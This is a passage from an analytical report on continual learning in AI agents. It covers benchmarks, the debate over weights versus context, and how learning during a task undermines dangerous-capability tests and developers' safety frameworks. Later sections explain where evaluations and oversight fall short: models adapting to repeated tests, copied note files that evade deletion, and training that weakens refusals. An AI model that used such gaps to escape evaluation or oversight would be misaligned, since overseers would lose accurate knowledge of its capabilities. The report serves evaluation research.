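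The naive sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences separated them much better by how well they picked up new knowledge. On naive sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need to better balance learning new things with reusing old ones reliably. A memory system may therefore look useless in a test only because it had nothing to reuse, and good results on closely related tasks don't rule out harm elsewhere.

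Some of that harm comes from applying a good lesson too widely. For example, the rule "enter the invoice before its account" is useful in the records program but would be wrong in most others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this over 12 rounds of code repair, with several recurring families of faults. It held the agents' saved skills fixed and varied only how widely the software offered each skill. This alone determined whether a skill that helped with one family of faults raised or lowered overall performance.

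### Sessions without resets

In a real job, files, half-finished work and old mistakes persist along with memory. Romain Froger and colleagues studied this in *No Reset* (2026; summarised in Voss, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, 2026). They turned two existing tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions all carry over. Agents that scored well on separate tasks did noticeably worse as context, files and errors built up.

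This decline could happen because the agent uses its long history badly or because its earlier mistakes made the later tasks harder. If the agent has attached 200 invoices to the wrong accounts, Tuesday's work on the records program is harder even for an agent with no history. The company could find out which by clearing the agent's memory on Tuesday while leaving the damaged records in place. If the agent then does better, the problem was how it used its history.

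Froger and colleagues' remedy was sequential reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on long sequences of tasks, rather than on separate tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so that it learns how its early actions affect later ones. According to Voss, the trained agents were more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task they had not been trained on. Lin and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they trained models across three episodes of the same game. In both cases the developers changed the weights before the job began, and the agent then learned from its context with the weights fixed.

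*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested what happens when an agent's code environment, which holds its loaded data and intermediate results, is reset partway through a long data-analysis job. Compared with no reset, the reset improved accuracy on the remaining questions in jobs where the agent had been doing badly and reduced it in jobs where the agent had been doing well. This makes sense if bad results accumulate in the environment just as good ones do.

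But chance could produce part of the same pattern. The researchers sorted the jobs by accuracy on the same questions they used for the comparison. An agent that was unlucky on those questions would tend to do better on a second attempt, with or without a reset, and a lucky one would tend to do worse. Sorting the jobs by accuracy on earlier questions would avoid this problem.

Agents in that study also took 4.3 fewer steps per question late in a job than early on. In Continual Learning Bench, needing fewer queries counts as success, but in that study the drop in steps may mean that the agents had stopped checking their earlier results. Taking fewer steps is therefore evidence of learning only if the answers stay correct.

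Persistent memory speeds up some work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on a series of research tasks, with and without memory resets. All five reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their memory, and on artificial tasks the benefit was larger later in the series. But most of the speedup came from finding a first valid solution earlier. When the researchers compared equal numbers of attempts starting from that solution, only Claude Sonnet still clearly benefited from memory. When they also subtracted the first solution's score, no agent did. Memory didn't consistently improve final results either. The agents had apparently learned how to get started on such tasks, but not how to improve a solution.

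*ContinualSkillBench* reports more favourable results. It has 100 tasks of increasing difficulty in each of five subject areas, designed so that skills from one task are useful in others. Working through the tasks in order generally improved agents' performance, but the amount varied widely between models and subjects.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, tests learning over a much shorter period. It places an agent in small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. The test measures how well an agent picks up a skill within one environment, whereas Continual Learning Bench measures improvement across separate tasks.

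When the test appeared, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified that result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

Each model's weights stayed fixed while it played, so it had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from its context. Models can now do this very well, but the March and November models had different weights, and it was training that made the later ones better at learning in context. The results do not show that context can replace training, or suggest that a March model could have reached 70% by playing for longer. If developers trained the newer models on similar games, some of the rise also reflects familiarity with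 this kind of puzzle.

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 percentage points because the surrounding software changed. That is more than most memory methods in this field have gained on any test. For the company, an agent's score with one set of software is therefore an uncertain guide to how fast it will learn with another.

### Whether lasting improvement needs weight updates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models may not need continual learning through weight updates. In his view, pretraining and reinforcement learning already give a model broad abilities, and a context window of a million tokens lets it learn the details of a job. He thinks making the window longer is a matter of engineering and computing cost and doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

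With notes, the same argument applies to jobs too long for the context window. After each task, the agent writes a few short reminders that stay in its context and longer documents that it can look up. If it sets aside 200,000 tokens for reminders and adds 2,000 a day, it has room for 100 working days of them. By then, its developer has probably released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. A company that had instead trained its own version of the old model would have to repeat the training on the new one.

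Patel argued the opposite in the same interview, saying that much of an employee's value comes from learning on the job. A video editor who has worked with someone for six months understands that person's audience and taste in a way that current models struggle to match. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. A clerk who has worked with the company's customer records for years may spot a duplicate at a glance without being able to list the signs, so the clerk's notes would leave out most of the skill.

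Asawa also expects weight updates to work better than managing context in the long run. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), he argues that they change the agent's expectations and how it represents a problem, and therefore what it tries next. He doubts that managing context will scale as well or stay as stable. He would train models from scratch to be good learners, then let their weights keep changing in use. He presents this as a research bet, and expects much of the progress over the next year or two to come from better use of context.

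The evidence supports part of each position. Agents do improve without weight updates, since every system in Continual Learning Bench had a positive average gain. Newer models also seem to learn better from their own notes. Asawa reports that Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Claude Fable, and that Fable did better than Opus or Sonnet when it managed its own memory. This favours Amodei's view, although Asawa is betting on the other one. The public ranking doesn't include Fable, though, and has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026.

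The claim that longer contexts are only an engineering problem is harder to support. Many models lose accuracy long before their windows are full, as Yen and colleagues found with state tracking. Zou and colleagues' explanation for Llama 3.1's collapse suggests that better training on long texts may fix this. But a larger window doesn't stop an agent from ignoring a saved rule or trusting an outdated one.

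Supporters of weight updates predict a higher ceiling on improvement, but they have no comparable results. Asawa and colleagues tested no system that changes its weights, and in the comparison of eight methods on the same material, most weight updates damaged something the model had learned earlier. The strongest evidence for changing the weights comes from training done before the agent starts the job, as in Froger and colleagues' experiments and the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Amodei's position already assumes such training.

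An agent can learn from raw examples without stating a rule, so tacit skill doesn't answer the question by itself. Sonnet 4.6 gained more from its whole history than from its notes, as one would expect if some useful knowledge was never put into words. This is weak evidence, because the history could also have included ordinary facts that the notes left out. In any case, the clerk's skill at spotting duplicates might fit in a context as several hundred labelled pairs of records.

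The two sides therefore differ most over skills that are hard to write down and also need more experience than a context window can hold. No sequence in Continual Learning Bench clearly tests such skills. The longest has 120 tasks, and Asawa acknowledges that sequences of this medium length may not have exposed the limits of keeping everything in context. Planned additions include longer sequences and tests of systems that update their weights. A sequence of a thousand pairs of customer records, each too long to keep, would compare the two approaches directly. If tacit skill needs weight updates, an agent with notes should stop improving early, while one that trains on its past decisions should keep gaining over its own cleared-memory baseline.

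## What learning during a task means for dangerous capability tests

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI system could help cause serious harm, for instance by assisting a cyberattack. Developers run such tests before releasing a model and use the results to help choose safeguards. A test that starts from an empty context measures what the model can do at the beginning of a job, but a harmful plan that takes days depends on what the model can do later, after it has read relevant material and seen some of its attempts fail.

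Models can already work for that long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That is plenty of time to learn, although the figure doesn't show whether the models improved as they worked. The records program can stand in for a dangerous task because the arithmetic is the same.

### Capability after practice

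Let s(M, n) be the chance that an agent succeeds at one step on a new case, given reference material M and n earlier attempts with feedback. A test from an empty context estimates s(nothing, 0). If a plan has k steps that succeed or fail independently, and the agent gets one try at each, the chance that the whole plan works is

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

Suppose the agent can practise in a test copy of the records program before it moves the real records in four steps. In this invented example, practice raises its success rate on a hard step from 5% to 40%, and easy steps always succeed 90% of the time:

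| | One hard step and three easy ones | Four hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 3.6% | 0.0006% |
| After practice | 29% | 2.6% |

Practice makes the plan 8 times as likely to succeed when one step is hard, and 8⁴ = 4,096 times as likely when all four are. The second figure depends heavily on the steps being independent. If all four steps need the same skill, such as ordering changes backwards, an agent that succeeds at one will probably succeed at the rest. In the extreme case, the whole plan is as likely to succeed as a single step, and practice raises that chance from 5% to 40%.

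Retries also raise the chance of success, even without learning. If an agent can recognise failure and try again, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 64% chance in 20. If each attempt has a 40% chance, five attempts give it a 92% chance. Learning therefore matters most when the agent has few attempts or nobody can reverse a mistake.

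Practice can also fail to help. Froger and colleagues' agents did worse in continuous sessions, so evaluators have to measure the effect of practice and can't correct for it by multiplying an empty-context score by a fixed factor.

### Designing a test that allows learning

*Learning on the Job* (2026) lets an agent learn while it is tested on the banking tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. The agent's memory starts empty and stays active through four trials of each task. In one version, the agent receives the verified solution after it fails. But the next trial repeats the same task, so the agent could copy that solution. Testing the agent on new banking tasks would show whether it had learned anything more general.

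For the records program, a test could work as follows:

1. Give some agents a manual and others no reference material.
2. Let each agent practise in a test copy, and report the result after every attempt.
3. After 0, 10, 20 and 40 attempts, copy the agent's context and saved files. Give the copy a set of new batches, with one try at each and no feedback, then delete it.
4. Repeat the whole process with several fresh agents.
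5. Report the tokens, time and memory tools each agent had.

The result is a curve for each condition. These invented scores show the share of new batches that the agents enter correctly:

| Practice attempts | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the manual | 5% | 6% | 15% | 40% |
| With the manual | 20% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts without the manual would conclude that practice hardly helps. But the curve without the manual is still rising at 40 attempts, so the agent may eventually do much better than 40%. Evaluators can use the gain measure from Continual Learning Bench and the four checks for acquisition to find out how much the agent learned, and whether it learned a rule or only repeated old batches.

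The budget limits what the result can establish. If each practice attempt takes 40 commands at 2,000 tokens each, 40 attempts use 3.2 million tokens and, at one command a minute, almost 27 hours. That many tokens won't fit in a 1-million-token context window, so the score also depends on compaction and notes. Evaluators who don't let the agent save notes might underestimate its abilities, especially if notes help it as much as they helped Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire in Anthropic's test.

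Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose long controlled runs of this kind, in which evaluators pause learning at intervals and measure the system's abilities and tendencies. They would use the results to train monitors that forecast how a deployed system will change. They describe two obstacles. Small differences early in a run may grow and make the outcome unpredictable, and a system may settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour, some of which the test runs never reach.

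Repeating the process with fresh agents reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one agent in 20 discovers the reverse-order rule early and then improves quickly. A set of ten runs would include no such agent about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Ten failures therefore leave considerable doubt about whether a system can reach a level of skill, although a single success would prove that it can.

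The conditions in which an agent practised can also change before it finishes a long plan. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need matched tests before and after a change. The tests should measure how long the agent takes to notice the change and recover, and whether it keeps the abilities that are still useful.

Testing a model on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task can show how quickly it learns an unfamiliar procedure, but can't establish how dangerous it is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. If a model quickly learns one step on that path, this matters less when the person using it could already do that step, or when another step remains out of reach.

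### What safety frameworks say

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. The 2026 versions partly account for models performing better after testing, mainly by considering tools and leaving a safety margin.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says its tests should use suitable scaffolding and computing power to estimate what people could build with the model. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. When judging the remaining risk, Google may also consider capability improvements after the assessment.

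The framework does not address learning within a task. Google typically checks whether a model's capabilities have changed after a post-training run, meaning training after pretraining. An agent that accumulates a month of notes has not gone through such a run. Google also monitors models after release, which might reveal any improvement from those notes, but only once the agent is in use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats the abilities brought out in a one-time attempt as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so. Both policies would help if a model improved during a task. However, OpenAI justifies the lower bound by citing progress in scaffolding and in methods of drawing out abilities, not learning by the agent.

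The framework also says that some evaluations can help rule out a model having reached a threshold. A low score from an empty context is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold if the agent would have time to practise. In 2025 OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning an area that could pose severe risks but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, but it doesn't address memory or learning within a task. An earlier version required a sixfold buffer in testing. Anthropic dropped that number in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine exactly how far below a threshold a model needed to be. The company can still revise its assessments as evidence arrives.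 In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A margin covers learning during a task only if it is larger than the improvement that learning produces. Suppose a developer sets a critical level at 40% success on a test and an alert threshold at 20%. A model that scores 5% from an empty context is far below both, yet in the example above it reaches the critical level after 40 attempts. Neither Google nor Anthropic bases its margin on a measured learning curve.

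### Tests built for a fixed model

Stephanie Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argues that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a static model. Before release, developers test the model and use reinforcement learning to make its behaviour acceptable. They publish the test results in a model card or system card. If the model keeps changing, those results may no longer describe it, and the tests and training cost too much to repeat after every change.

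In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day (500 companies × 1,440 minutes).

A model that is tested repeatedly may also adapt to the tests. Deleting the tested copy, as in the procedure above, prevents this as long as nobody feeds the results back to the original agent. Chan suggests two other methods that might still work, which are running classifiers on a system's outputs while people use it and checking its behavior for consistency. Consistency checks are useful when the correct answer changes over time. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws currently are. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

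It is less clear whether this argument applies to agents with fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) limits the problem to changing weights and treats memory and document retrieval separately. It holds that an evaluation of a fixed model stays valid until the next release. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead count both stored memory and learning within a session as forms of continual learning that need new tests.

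The evidence on in-context learning favours the broader view, because an agent's behaviour changes with its context even when its weights don't. An evaluation run with an empty context is accurate for that condition, but it may poorly predict how the agent will behave with a month of notes in its context.

### Skill held in text or in weights

For oversight, the two routes differ mainly in how easily people can find a skill and remove it:

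| | Skill held in text | Skill trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the notes and logs | People need methods for interpreting the network, which are still immature |
| Testing | Run the same model with and without the text | Compare the model with a saved earlier version |
| Removal | Delete the text and every copy | Restore an earlier version, which also discards everything learned since |
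| Persistence | Until the session ends or someone deletes the files | In every session |

As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Training also changes the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests, so training a model while it works could unintentionally weaken those refusals. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and logging what it learns. When an agent stores what it learns as written notes, their version history already provides much of that log.

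An article in Lawfare suggests that training during use might only give a model better memory or a longer context, but could also add dangerous abilities. One reason to expect more than better memory or a longer context is that skills learned this way may persist as the model learns new ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost much of their Manchu when they started Kalamang. A version of Llama 3 with added blocks of weights that update at different speeds kept nearly all of it.

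Text is easier to oversee than weights, but not as easy as the table implies. Saved files outlast the session, and an agent can share them. *Learning on the Job* reports that accumulated memory transfers across models, so one model's notes could help another model that nobody had tested with them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that text files are much easier to copy than weights. Deleting a file removes the skill only if there are no other copies.

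The amount of text also makes review difficult. A full window of 1 million tokens holds roughly 730,000 English words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so reviewers would need software to search most of it. People can't read a cartridge at all, and reused caches may contain traces of deleted text.

Even a reviewer who reads everything may misjudge what the agent can do. A model can infer the reverse-order rule from a log of several hundred sealed batches even if the rule isn't written there, so the reviewer may miss an ability the agent has. The reviewer may also find a rule in the agent's notes and wrongly assume the agent can use it, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents often ignore lessons in their notes.

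Evaluators therefore have to test the agent with its accumulated text, which doesn't exist before release. Developers could write artificial memories, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that it would be hard to make these reproduce months of events that build on one another. Testing real agents at regular intervals would avoid this problem but cost more. Fixed weights make those tests easier to interpret. If an agent enters 40% of new batches correctly with its notes and 5% without them, the notes account for the difference.
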